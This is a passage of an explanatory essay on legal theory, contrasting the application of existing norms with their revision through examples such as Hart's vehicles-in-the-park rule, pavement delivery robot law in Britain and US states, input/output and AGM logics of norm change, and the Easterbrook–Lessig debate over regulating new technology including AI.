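# Applying Existing Norms or Revising Them: Governing Transformative Technology

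## What is the difference between applying a norm and revising it?

A norm is a general statement of what people must, may or must not do. Legislatures write norms into statutes, states into treaties, and companies into published policies. When a new technology lets people do things that the drafters never had in mind, whoever governs it can apply the existing norms to the new facts or change the norms. Legal philosophers often illustrate this choice with an example from Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, which imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but Hart asked whether the rule also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. A park warden today might ask the same about a delivery robot, a small electric box on wheels that carries groceries along the pavement while a person supervises it from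 a distance.

Suppose one of these robots comes through the gate carrying somebody's lunch, and the warden decides that it is a vehicle and turns it back. The warden is applying the norm, which means working out what an unchanged norm requires in a particular case. The warden has to interpret the word "vehicle" to do this, but the decision settles only that one delivery.

The city's lawyers might instead decide what "vehicle" means for all such machines, and tell every warden that the word covers anything with wheels and a motor. They would then be interpreting the norm, which means settling its meaning where the wording left the case open. The wording on the sign at the gate would stay the same. If the city council replaces the sign with one that bans vehicles except delivery robots moving at walking pace, it has revised the norm, and different duties now follow from the same facts.

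The robot's owner may not notice whether the rule was applied or revised, but the difference becomes clear when somebody objects. A court can find that the warden or the lawyers misread the existing rule. Because the council made a new rule instead of interpreting the old one, critics can object only that the new rule is unwise or that the council had no power to make it.

Hart's account of why the robot is a hard case starts with language. A general word such as "vehicle" must have standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate a rule. Around this core of settled meaning lies what Hart called a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instances but lack others. The robot has wheels and a motor, like a car, but it carries nobody and keeps to the footpath. Hart observed that human invention keeps producing such variants. People cannot classify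 them by deduction, which can begin only after somebody has decided whether the robot counts as a vehicle, and that person must take responsibility for the decision. Hart granted that a sound decision here seems to rest on some idea of what the law ought to be. The robot may enter if the rule is meant to keep the park quiet, but perhaps not if it is meant to protect small children. Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. He thought it an advantage on the whole, because it lets people apply a rule sensibly to cases its drafters did not foresee.

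Legal theorists dispute how much the core settles. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), which opened a long argument. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart used the park example to show that rules have clear applications with uncertainty at the edges, while Fuller insisted that the language of a rule could never determine any legal outcome by itself. An ambulance that drives in to fetch a collapsed runner helps illustrate Fuller's point. It is clearly a vehicle, but hardly anybody would fine the driver. If Fuller was right, even easy cases take some interpretation. The dispute matters less for new machines, because on either view the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether the rule covers the robot.

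### One machine under two laws

Britain has a real counterpart to Hart's rule. The Highways Act 1835 prohibits driving "carriages" on the footpath, and the UK Government still relies on it to limit vehicle use on pavements. Hendy (2026), writing as a transport minister, confirmed in *Letter to Baroness Butler Sloss* that Section 72 of the Act also makes cycling on the pavement an offence, with some exceptions.

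The legal status of delivery robots in Britain is unsettled. In a letter, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, Hendy (2025) thought that they probably count as mechanically propelled vehicles, and also as "motor vehicles" if they are intended or adapted for use on the road, which in British law includes the pavement. He added that the question was for the courts, which had not yet tested it. Living Streets (2026), a charity that campaigns for pedestrians, complained to the transport secretary that companies were running the robots in Sheffield, Leeds, Cambridge, Bristol and other cities although no British statute defines them.

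By the summer of 2026 ministers had turned to revision. In *Delivery Services*, Hendy (2026) conceded that the existing framework does not give businesses the certainty they need to invest. He promised that the government would, "when Parliamentary time allows", create a new legal category of low-speed, zero-emission vehicles that will include pavement robots. According to the Department for Transport's *Delivery Services* (2026), a written answer from July, the government plans to hold a trial first, under powers it is seeking from Parliament, and will consult the public before bringing any permanent regulations into force.

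Several American states had already rewritten their laws. Virginia was the first, in 2017, and under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, a robot on a sidewalk has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Texas adopted a similar rule in 2019, in the Texas Transportation Code's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws*. In 2020, Pennsylvania's legislators declared that a robot "shall not be deemed a vehicle" (quoted in FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?*). So if Hendy read British law correctly, the operator of a robot in Leeds must meet the requirements for motor vehicles, while the operator of a similar robot in Austin must meet roughly those for pedestrians, with some extra duties.

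### The basic terms

The Texas law is short, and it contains an instance of every term that the rest of the subject needs.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | In the Texas Transportation Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | A general statement of what people must, may or must not do | "Return books within three weeks" | A robot must display lights at night |
| Addressee | A person or body that a norm binds and that must work out what it requires | The library's borrower | The business that operates the robot |
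| Rule | A norm that fixes its content in advance | "At most 50 km/h" | At most 10 miles per hour in a pedestrian area |
| Standard | A norm that leaves part of its content for people to settle case by case | "Drive with reasonable care" | A robot must "not unreasonably interfere with" other traffic |
| Regulative norm | A norm that requires, forbids or permits conduct | "No smoking on the train" | A robot must yield the right-of-way to all other traffic |
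| Constitutive norm | A norm that fixes what counts as something | "A child, for ticket prices, is anyone under 12" | A robot that complies with the law "is not considered to be a vehicle" |

Both regulative and constitutive norms can take the form of rules or standards. A railway that sells child tickets to "anyone under 12" is using a constitutive rule. If it sold them to "anyone who is still a child", it would be using a constitutive standard, and passengers and staff would often disagree about who qualified.

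Constitutive norms require nothing of anyone on their own. They take effect through the regulative norms that use the words they define. The sentence that excludes compliant robots from the class of vehicles applies to a whole title of the Texas code, so legislators released operators from every duty the title attaches to vehicles without having to amend each one.

The revised law still has to be applied. Somebody has to judge when a robot interferes "unreasonably". Robots must follow the provisions for pedestrians unless a provision "cannot by its nature apply to the device", so officers and courts must decide which provisions those are. The exemption covers only a robot that its operator runs in compliance with the law. A robot that speeds along the sidewalk at 15 miles per hour falls outside it, and a court may then have to answer Hart's original question of whether the thing is a vehicle.

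### Who applies and who revises

The people who apply norms are mostly those who deal with particular cases: courts, inspectors, police officers and companies' compliance staff. Revision usually belongs to bodies with authority to set norms for everyone concerned, such as legislatures, treaty conferences and, for a company's own policies, its board. That authority also comes from norms. In his later book, as EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* summarises it, Hart separated primary rules, which impose duties, from secondary rules, which provide for creating, modifying and enforcing law.

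Texas divides the work among several levels of authority. The state legislature set a limit of 10 miles per hour for pedestrian areas. A local authority may lower the limit to as little as 7 miles per hour if it finds 10 unreasonable or unsafe for an area. Peace officers enforce the resulting limit.

Regulators both apply norms and revise them, sometimes working on the same text. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must produce a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles, and the transport secretary must have particular regard to it when deciding whether a given vehicle may drive itself, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The department has drafted ten principles and set the level of safety at that of a "careful and competent" human driver, which is a standard rather than a rule. The technology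 industry's trade association approved and preferred principles about behaviour to numerical targets, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. It also asked for further guidance on implementing the principles, which standards usually need because someone must still work out what they require in practice. Parliament must approve the final version, so the department cannot settle the principles alone.

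Courts fit the scheme less neatly, because they also change the law. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, whom Hart defended on this point, held that judges must legislate when they decide cases in the penumbra. But they do it differently from parliaments. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *Certainty and Flexibility in the Law* (2025) that judges have no democratic mandate to change the law simply by deciding to. They must justify each decision from principles that the legal community already accepts. They also see only what the parties put before them, whereas a government preparing a bill can commission research, have experts assess it, and answer to voters for the outcome. Courts therefore make new law almost as a by-product of settling disputes.

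*Donoghue v Stevenson*, a British case of 1932, illustrates the method. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that held a decomposing snail. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but the House of Lords held that she could sue it for negligence. The judgment could be read as covering only ginger beer, all drinks, food, or anything made in a factory. Later courts chose to read it widely, whereas a parliament could have listed the products covered from the start.

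The two methods also produce different kinds of norm. Sales reasoned that Parliament can set strict, bright-line rules because it can always amend them later. Judges cannot foresee future cases or start again as freely, so they tend to state open-textured principles that later judges can extend or confine. Sales borrowed an earlier judge's comparison, in which Lord Reid likened the common law to hand-made shoes and legislation to mass-produced ones, which are cheap but do not always fit. One drawback of the common law for new technology is that a court cannot rule until someone brings a suitable dispute, and in Britain the robots spread from city to city without anyone bringing one.

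### When the technology is transformative

For the purposes of governance, a technology is transformative when it changes many activities at once, quickly, and in ways that the people who wrote existing norms did not foresee. This is a matter of degree, and a delivery robot, for example, affects only a few norms about pavements and traffic. Writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer similarly treated emerging technologies as a task for governments because they can alter and even disrupt existing social orders, often in uncertain ways. Their examples include artificial intelligence, gene editing, and the digital platforms that remade taxi services and short-term lodging.

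Breadth matters because many norms acquire doubtful cases in the same few years, and courts and inspectors may well decide them differently. If the change is also fast, disputes arise before precedents have accumulated. The lack of foresight causes a subtler problem, because interpreters usually rely on a norm's purpose in doubtful cases, and a purpose formed with horse-drawn carriages in mind may not settle how the norm applies to a machine that drives itself.

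Applying a norm and revising it can lead to each other, although the park example makes them look like alternatives. British ministers turned to revision because the old law left businesses unsure, and the Texas legislators' revision gave their officers new wording to apply.

Revision tends to dominate when the risks have not yet materialised because lawmakers, unlike courts, need not wait for an accident. In Berkley, Michigan, councillors banned electric bikes from public parks and sidewalks to prevent injuries before they happen, according to CBS News' *Berkley City Council passes ordinance to prohibit e-bikes on sidewalks*. A man who works in the town objected that he had not seen the bikes cause trouble in parks. The British MP Alex Sobel wants Parliament to act early on artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes his bill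 of September 2026, which combines a constitutive norm with a regulative one. It defines artificial superintelligence by a system's capability to override or evade human authorities and so cause serious damage to national security, and it forbids anyone to develop, deploy or operate such a system. Such bills rarely become law, and this one lacks government backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

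If those who govern keep revising norms, people may struggle to know what to do. Lord Reid remarked in 1972 that people "want two inconsistent things," for the law to be certain and for it to move with the times. A company that buys a thousand robots under one definition of "vehicle," for example, has good reason to ask how long that definition will last.

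## Where does applying end and revising begin?

A change in someone's duties does not prove that anyone has revised a norm. A park warden who turns away a delivery robot changes what its owner has to do, and so does a council that rewrites the sign at the gate, but only the council revises a norm. Logicians distinguish the two cases by listing norms and facts separately and asking which list has changed. Broersen, Gabbay and Van Der Torre (2012), in *Discussion paper*, call a change in obligations first-order and a change in the norms behind them second-order.

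### Norms as pairs, facts as inputs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced the logic that keeps these lists apart, input/output logic, in 2000. A norm in this logic is a pair (a, x), in which a is a condition and x is what ought to be the case when the condition holds. The letter N stands for a whole set of such pairs, and A for a set of statements that describe the situation. An output operator then produces out(N, A), the set of everything that ought to be the case in that situation. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, gives the simplest operator as

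out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

where Cn stands for the logical consequences of whatever follows it in brackets. The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards. One first draws the logical consequences of the facts, then collects the demands of every norm whose condition is among them, and finally draws the logical consequences of those demands.

Ordinary logic deals in statements that are true or false. A command such as "close the door" is neither, so writing a norm as an ordinary statement, "if a, then x", creates a mismatch. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts this mismatch, which logicians call Jørgensen's dilemma, among the roots of the paradoxes in older logics of obligation. Stolpe (2010), in *Norm-system revision*, gives the example of a Norwegian regulation that closes all shops on Sundays,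 except those that deal mainly in groceries and have less than a hundred square metres of sales area. It would be hard to argue that this norm is true. The Norwegian authorities laid it down for political reasons, and writing it as a bare pair of a and x records only that they laid it down.

Treating norms as ordinary statements also causes problems when people break them. Suppose that nobody may kill and that somebody has killed. If the norm were an ordinary statement, it would contradict the fact, and every conclusion follows from a contradiction. As Steen explains, input/output logic avoids this because the violation leaves N unchanged and the duty not to kill stays in the output even when the facts include a killing.

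In this notation, people who apply norms work from A and leave N alone, while people who revise norms change N.

### A threshold and a duty

A hypothetical statute on AI models contains two norms. The constitutive norm classifies a model as high-risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (EU law has a similar threshold). The regulative norm requires developers to evaluate high-risk models. One developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A rival finds a more efficient method and builds an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold.

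| What happens | Operations in training | Threshold in the statute | Must the developer evaluate the model? | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first developer finishes its model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Yes | Application |
| The rival finishes its model | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | No | Application |
| The rival trains its model further | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Yes | Application |
| The rival does no more training, but the legislature lowers the threshold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Yes | Revision |

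The rival could come under the same duty if it trained its model for longer, which would be an application of the existing rule, or if the legislature moved the threshold, which would be a revision.

The rival's original exemption may well look silly. If the statute is meant to get powerful models examined, the threshold is underinclusive, since it misses a model that is just as powerful. But an inspector who sees this still cannot derive a duty to evaluate from these two norms. Someone has to change N. In the last row of the table, the legislature does so by rewriting the definition, leaving the sentence that imposes the duty unchanged.

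The legislature could instead leave the definition alone and add a separate duty to evaluate any model above 10²⁴ operations. The rival would have the same duty to evaluate either way. The two methods differ if the statute has other rules for high-risk models, such as a duty to report accidents. Lowering the threshold would extend that duty to the rival, whereas adding a separate duty to evaluate would not. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, call these further effects the network effects of a change, and observe that lawmakers seldom recognise all of them at once.

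Applying a fixed N can still go wrong, because somebody has to supply the facts. Wiles points to tax software, the clearest success so far in turning law into code. When it produces illegal results, the cause is usually that someone manipulated how real events were sorted into accounting categories, and seldom an error in the arithmetic. A developer near the threshold would be similarly tempted to manipulate its count of operations.

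### Chaining a definition to a duty

The example skips a step. If both norms are in the same set, the simplest operator yields only that a model at 2 × 10²⁵ operations is high-risk. It does not yield the duty to evaluate, because that duty has "high-risk" as its condition, and "high-risk" was not among the initial facts. Deriving the duty requires the reusable version of the logic, out₃, which feeds results back in as inputs until nothing new comes out. Steen illustrates the difference with three norms: given a, it ought to be x; given b, it ought to be y; given both x and y, it ought to be z. From the facts a and b, the simplest operator yields x and y, while the reusable one also yields z.

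Feeding results back is safe for definitions but risky for duties. Wiles gives the example of a person who should work out daily, and who should eat plenty if they work out daily. Under simple chaining, this person should eat plenty even if they never exercise, because chaining treats the duty to exercise as already fulfilled. The same could happen in the statute if developers who have evaluated a model had to publish the results. A developer who skipped the evaluation would then have a duty to publish results that do not exist. Wiles fixes this by combining the outputs into a single duty to work out and eat plenty, so there is no separate duty to eat plenty.

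Maranhão and colleagues instead separate constitutive norms from regulative norms. The constitutive set takes the facts as input and produces classifications, and the regulative set takes both the facts and those classifications. A definition can then trigger a duty even with the simplest operator, without any duty being fed back as if it were a fact. The separation also keeps "high-risk" off the list of things that ought to be so, where a single set would put it, wrongly suggesting that the developer has a duty to make its model dangerous.

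### How to take a norm out

The main theory of how to change N grew out of work in the early 1980s by Carlos Alchourrón, an Argentine legal philosopher, and Makinson on what it means to remove a norm from a legal code. Peter Gärdenfors, who had been studying counterfactuals, joined them, and in 1985 the three published a general theory of how to change a body of statements. The theory, called AGM after their initials, became the most popular formal account of how a rational person changes their beliefs. Guido Boella, Gabriella Pigozzi and van der Torre brought it back to norms in 2009 by combining it with input/output logic, and Stolpe did the same independently a year later. He thought their version was weak because it listed the properties a good repeal should have but gave no procedure for carrying one out.

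AGM defines three operations. Expansion adds a statement without checking whether it is consistent with the others. Contraction removes a statement, along with enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it. Revision, in AGM's narrow sense, adds a statement while keeping the whole set consistent. Stolpe calls this last operation "amendment" when it is applied to norms. That term is less confusing, because adding and repealing norms also revise a body of law.

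Lowering the threshold in the imaginary statute shows why amendment takes more than addition. Assume that the statute also classes every model at or below 10²⁵ operations as not high-risk, as most readers would take for granted. A legislature that merely adds "over 10²⁴ counts as high-risk" has made the rival's model both high-risk and not high-risk. It has to remove the old classification for such models first and add the new one afterwards. In AGM this recipe is the Levi identity. For a body of statements K and a new statement p,

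K \* p = (K − ¬p) + p

which means that one contracts K until it no longer implies that p is false, and then adds p. Boella and colleagues proved that the recipe also works for norms.

Contraction is the difficult step. AGM requires as small a change as possible, but often more than one small change would do. Maranhão and colleagues give the example of a regulation with two norms, that Brasília is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be in the capital. The legislature then enacts a third, that the federal administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. Neither old norm contradicts the new one by itself, but together they imply an unwritten duty to keep the administration in Brasília, which conflicts with it. At least one of the old norms must be removed, and the legislature has not indicated which.

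Lawyers could keep Brasília as the capital and drop the norm that ties the administration to it. This is plausible, but if another norm gives the capital a budget for housing federal offices, Brasília would receive money for offices it no longer has. They could instead keep the tie and drop Brasília's status. No norm would then name Rio as the capital, but naming any other city would bring the contradiction back. Or they could drop both old norms, which would leave the capital undefined and every other norm that mentions it uncertain. This seems wasteful, but AGM allows lawyers who have no reason to prefer either smaller cut to keep only what survives both.

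The theory rules out keeping all three norms, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining options to choose. Critics of AGM see this as a defect. Maranhão and colleagues reply that lawyers do face such choices and that a good model should display them, though they concede that the theory still lacks criteria for making them. I find the reply convincing within that limit, because a method that always returned one answer would have to make the lawyers' choice for them without showing it.

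Lawyers have their own rules for resolving conflicts between norms. A norm from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source, a later norm over an earlier one, and a specific norm over a general one. The last two rules can conflict. Suppose a new statute lets companies that run federal roads exploit the roadsides commercially, while an older one gives electricity distributors the right to use roadsides for their lines. If the road company wants to charge the distributor rent, the rule about later norms supports the company, and the rule about specific norms seems to support the distributor. But it is disputable which norm is more specific, since the older one is more specific about who uses the land and the newer one about which land it is.

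A legislature that repeals a norm and later re-enacts it may not get the old system back. Under AGM's recovery requirement, anyone who gives up a statement and then adds it back should regain everything they had before. Boella and colleagues showed that, for norms, recovery conflicts with the other basic requirements under both the simple and the reusable operator, although all of them can hold together under an operator that reasons by cases.

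The wording of a code can affect later revisions even when it does not change anyone's present duties. Suppose the imaginary statute also explicitly required developers to evaluate models above 10²⁵ operations. This requirement would be redundant, because the duty already follows from the other two norms. But if the legislature later raised the threshold for "high-risk" to 10²⁶, the developer with the model at 2 × 10²⁵ would no longer have to evaluate it under the shorter statute, but arguably still would under the longer one. Maranhão and colleagues make this point with an age limit in criminal law.

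### Validity, efficacy and software as literature

A norm can belong to a legal system without having any effect. Maranhão and colleagues say a norm has validity if it belongs to the system, and efficacy if it can produce effects during a given period. During a pandemic, for example, a government might suspend parts of the law on renting homes. The suspended norms remain valid, but landlords cannot rely on them. A norm can also have effects after it leaves the system, as when a court applies a repealed norm to events that took place before the repeal.

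Suspending a norm counts as revision even though its text stays intact, because somebody has to enact the suspension and different duties then follow from the same facts. No revision occurs when a statute passed this year takes effect on a date next year. People's duties change on that date, but an existing norm had already set it, and the date's arrival is one of the facts in A.

In the legal history of software, application and revision have alternated. The 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights classed software as a "literary work". This new constitutive norm spared lawmakers from writing separate laws for programs. Existing copyright norms now applied to source code, so its owner could control who copied it, distributed it or made derivative works from it. Lawyers also extended the protection by analogy. Since copyright already covered an original arrangement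 of other people's writings, it could also cover the original structure of a program.

But authors have moral rights as well as economic ones, including in some countries the right to withdraw a work they regret. A novelist who has come to hate an early book may deserve that right, but it is much less welcome for software, because companies may be running the program its author wants to withdraw. According to Maranhão and colleagues, several jurisdictions removed the unwanted rights, though they name only Brazil. A 1998 Brazilian law made moral rights inapplicable to software, except the right to be recognised as the author and the right to oppose unauthorised changes that could harm the author's reputation.

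These exemptions affected the idea of copyright. Lawyers had originally understood copyright as tied to the author's personality, but that view became harder to maintain once the law protected a large class of works while withholding most of the personal rights. The lawmakers who classified software as literature probably did not intend this effect.

It is unclear whether Brazil changed the validity or the efficacy of the norms on moral rights when it exempted software from them. Maranhão and colleagues describe the provision both ways, once as a law that made the norms inapplicable to software and once as an example of derogation, which they define as removing a norm from the system. Both descriptions are defensible, because moral rights remain in full force for novels, but the norm that gave them to software authors no longer exists. For partial exemptions, then, the two terms seem to describe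 the same act.

### When courts change what counts

Courts face the same choice between changing a definition and changing a duty, and they can make it without altering the text of the law. In the model that Maranhão and colleagues build from Brazilian cases, police with a search order may examine a suspect's property, but they need a separate interception order for communications. Text messages stored on a phone seem to be both, so an officer with only a search order would be permitted to read them as property and forbidden to read them as communications.

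In 2014 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that a WhatsApp conversation on a seized phone was like ongoing correspondence and counted as written communication, so the police needed an interception order. In 2016 the same court held that messages on a phone were stored data, and therefore property that a search order covers. Germany's Constitutional Court likewise treated data on a seized phone as comparable to information in a paper document, partly because the owner could have destroyed the data. Maranhão and colleagues read the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Riley v. California* (2014), a case about searches during an arrest, as leaving the definitions alone and instead exempting the digital contents of phones from the power to search.

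Maranhão and colleagues treat all of these rulings as changes to N. In their model, a court can end the contradiction by deleting any one of five norms. Two of these are regulative, and deleting either would be drastic, because the police would lose their explicit authority to search property or the ban on reading communications without an interception order would disappear. The Brazilian and German judges chose among the definitions instead. In Brazil, an officer with only a search order could not lawfully read the messages under the 2014 ruling but could under the 2016 ruling. The officer's duty changed while the facts stayed the same, although both decisions took the form of interpretation.

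### Justifying a norm and applying it

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. According to Eriksen's *Democratic or jurist made law?*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that norms are valid only if everyone they affect could agree to them in a rational discussion. "Valid" here means worthy of agreement, whereas for Maranhão and colleagues it means only that a norm belongs to the system. An unjust statute could therefore be valid in their sense but not in Habermas's.

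One complaint against this approach is that it ignores context. People who discuss whether a norm is equally good for all cannot foresee every situation in which somebody will invoke it. Klaus Günther, a German legal theorist, answered this complaint by distinguishing two kinds of discussion, and Habermas adopted the distinction. In a discussion of justification, people ask whether everybody could accept the norm. In a discussion of application, they ask whether the norm is appropriate in a particular situation, given its details and the people involved. In *The Sense of Appropriateness*, Günther argues that most objections to moral and legal principles are really objections to how somebody has applied them. He considers it a misunderstanding to think that a justified principle settles its own application in every case.

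Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in its high-risk model that lets attackers steal users' data. It has a corrected version ready, but the statute requires a new evaluation before release, which would take six weeks. The developer can object to the delay without thinking evaluation is a bad requirement. It may simply believe that the duty to protect users should come first in this situation.

Critics object that Günther's two discussions cannot be kept apart. Part of what a norm means is where it applies, and the people who write it cannot settle that in advance, because a norm does not mechanically determine its cases. But those cases are the reason for having the norm, so if nobody can know what it means until people apply it, nobody can finish justifying it beforehand. The critics regard this as a conceptual point that would hold even if the people writing the norm had excellent information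 about the future, because a list of foreseen cases does not include the judgement that a norm is the appropriate one for a case.

Günther's best reply is to accept that justification is always incomplete and say that this is why people need a separate discussion of application. He can add that without the distinction between justifying and applying norms, people could not tell a bad norm from a good norm applied in the wrong situation. If the data leak showed that nobody had properly justified the duty to evaluate, hardly any norm would be justified, because almost any norm would be absurd to follow in some imaginable situation.

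I think this reply works less well for a series of decisions than for a single one. Suppose an inspector lets one developer release an urgent correction early, then a second and a third. Developers will come to rely on an exception for security corrections. Anyone defending that exception has to show that it is acceptable to everyone it affects, including people who will use unevaluated models, which is a question about justification. Günther's two questions remain distinct, but answering the question about application often enough raises the one about justification.

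Eriksen also has reservations about Günther's distinction, because he thinks it cannot guarantee correct decisions. But he prefers it to the approach of another German theorist, Robert Alexy, who regards legal argument as a special case of moral and practical argument in general. Eriksen criticises Alexy for blurring the difference between making law and applying it.

### How sharp the line is

The line between applying and revising is exact if everyone agrees on what N contains. People rarely agree completely, because N could be only the enacted text or could also include the accepted understandings of what counts as what. If N is only the text, the Brazilian judges revised nothing, but the police could not tell from the text alone what to do. Maranhão and colleagues describe identifying, interpreting and applying law as circular for this reason. Lawyers must interpret norms to find out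 whether those norms conflict, and a conflict may mean that one of them is no longer valid.

A useful test is whether the existing norms, as people understood them just before a decision, already settled the question. In the case behind the Brazilian ruling of 2014, the norms seemed to support two contradictory answers, so the court was interpreting them. The 2016 ruling replaced the answer that the same court had given two years earlier. For an officer who had planned around the earlier ruling, this was in effect a revision. The distinction is unclear in cases where people disagree about whether the law was already settled.

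Mathematics alone does not separate applying a norm from revising it. Stolpe discusses data-protection laws that forbid the processing of personal information except in listed circumstances, such as when the person consents. When an exception applies, the general ban drops out of the norms in force for that case, and he models this with the same contraction operation that he uses for a repeal. The formal step is the same whether the exception was in the statute from the start or a judge has just added it. A logic that records only which conclusions survive does not show who added the exception or when, which is the only difference between the two cases. Alchourrón objected in the 1990s that logics of this kind, in which a norm holds by default and gives way to exceptions, hide the revision of a premise, which he wanted to be visible.

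There are practical reasons to revise norms openly. When legislators repeal or amend a norm, the change usually takes effect on publication or at a later date. A court that presents its decision as what the norm meant all along can apply it to things people did years ago. If a regulator "interpreted" a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to cover any model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵, a rival that had built such a model with less compute would find that it had been breaking the law since the day it finished the model. An open revision would also prompt people to ask which other norms depend on the term "high-risk", and whether a different small change would do less damage.

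People sometimes revise a norm without realising it. Wiles asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to translate four English legal statements into executable code. Three of the four translations ran and looked correct but contained the wrong norm. Two of those three placed obligations on the wrong people, although the comments beside the code in one of them gave the correct expectation. The test was tiny and the model is old, but an organisation that used such code to check its compliance would be following a norm that no authority had enacted, while believing that it was only applying the law.

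## How far can existing norms be applied to a new technology?

In *Structuring Techlaw*, the American law professors Crootof and Ard (2021) answer the complaint that law cannot keep up with technology by arguing that people can apply most existing law to most new technologies most of the time. They use roughly this example: someone who invents a new gadget must obey commercial law when selling it and will owe damages for hitting a neighbour with it, even though no legislator has heard of it.

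There are good reasons to apply existing norms before writing new ones. Existing norms are in force now. British ministers are still waiting for parliamentary time to legislate on delivery robots, but a pedestrian knocked down by one can already sue the operator for negligence. Existing norms also have a history of use. Judges have spent more than ninety years working out what *Donoghue v Stevenson* requires of manufacturers, so lawyers can tell a company in some detail how much care to take with an unfamiliar product. A new statute has no such history, and the first people to litigate under it pay the legal costs of establishing what it requires.

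Many old norms have public backing. Americans argued for years over the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and most know roughly what it forbids in hiring. If an agency wrote special rules for hiring software, few people outside the industry would read them.

General norms also prohibit harms regardless of the tool used. A swindler commits fraud whether using a letter, a telephone or a synthetic copy of somebody's voice. Norms that name the tool have to be updated repeatedly. The 1872 US federal mail fraud statute covered only schemes that used the post, and Congress did not add a matching offence for schemes by wire and radio until 1952.

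### The law of the horse

*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) gives the best-known argument for relying on general law. Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, more or less told a conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no such subject. He recalled that Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, had been proud that the school offered no course on "the law of the horse". Many cases concern horse sales, horse racing or people kicked by horses. But a student would learn more about liability for injuries from a general course than from reading every case about kicks, because the principles that decide those cases have little to do with horses.

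Easterbrook also argued that anyone who tailored the law to computer networks would be tailoring it to mistaken beliefs. He thought that lawyers' beliefs about computers and predictions about new technology were very likely to be false, and that his own knowledge would be out of date in five years. He advised lawyers to "develop a sound law of intellectual property, then apply it to computer networks".

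Easterbrook did not think the existing law was sound, though. Judges had still not settled how much a researcher may photocopy, and he doubted that people who had failed to settle the rules for photocopiers would do better with computers. He was willing to see Congress amend the Copyright Act to make clear that authors control the electronic transmission of their work, and he wanted firmer property rights in internet addresses. He accepted revisions that brought computers under general principles of property and contract, but objected to a separate body of law for one kind of machine.

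In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that general rules often depend on unstated facts about the world. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because children cannot easily hide their age. In the 1990s, a website could not tell a child from an adult, so the same ban would either protect few children or place a heavy burden on adults. Privacy had changed in a similar way. In a physical shop, customers would notice a guard writing down their names or an employee timing how long they looked at each shelf, and could shop elsewhere. An online shop can record all of this without the customer noticing.

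Lessig concluded that four things constrain people: law, social custom, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it or have built it. Online, the architecture is code, which programmers can rewrite. Governments therefore have a choice that Easterbrook had overlooked. They can change the law to suit the new facts, or push for changes to the code that restore the facts the old law relied on, for instance by making it easier for websites to check ages.

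This reply does not refute Easterbrook's warning about prediction, but Lessig's examples show that changes in the world can alter a norm's effects even when its wording stays the same.

The same dispute has resumed over AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that existing law covers many of the harms people fear. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, published a notice on AI that reminded firms of existing rules and created no new duties. Judges have used the ordinary rules of professional conduct to punish lawyers who filed briefs citing cases invented by a chatbot. In 2023 Rohit Chopra, then head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that existing laws contain no exemption for AI. But Cato concedes that some old rules fit AI badly, and that an overzealous agency could stretch them far enough to block useful products.

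In *No new acronyms required*, Clearwater, a partner at the law firm Dentons, draws on both Easterbrook and Lessig. He expects privacy, civil-rights and consumer-protection law to be the main law governing AI in 2026, with narrow additions where the gaps are undeniable. But his advice is for companies that buy and use AI, and he says little about those that build the most advanced models.

Others have long thought that the technology needs institutions of its own. Crootof and Ard cite Ryan Calo, who argued for a federal robotics commission in 2014, and Andrew Tutt, who in 2017 called for "an FDA for algorithms", a reference to the agency that approves American medicines. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) describes a similar camp today, which sees generative AI as a new class of technology whose scale and autonomy call for new laws. Wang and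 Barocas think it is unsettled whether generative AI needs new laws, but they give a reason to keep regulating by use. One general-purpose model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and debug code. These uses could cause very different harms, so a law aimed at the model has to rely on technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are often poor proxies for the harms.

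### How an analogy carries a rule over

People usually reason by analogy when they apply a norm to something its drafters never saw. They identify the features of the new thing that matter under the norm, find the nearest settled case that shares them, and apply the rule from that case.

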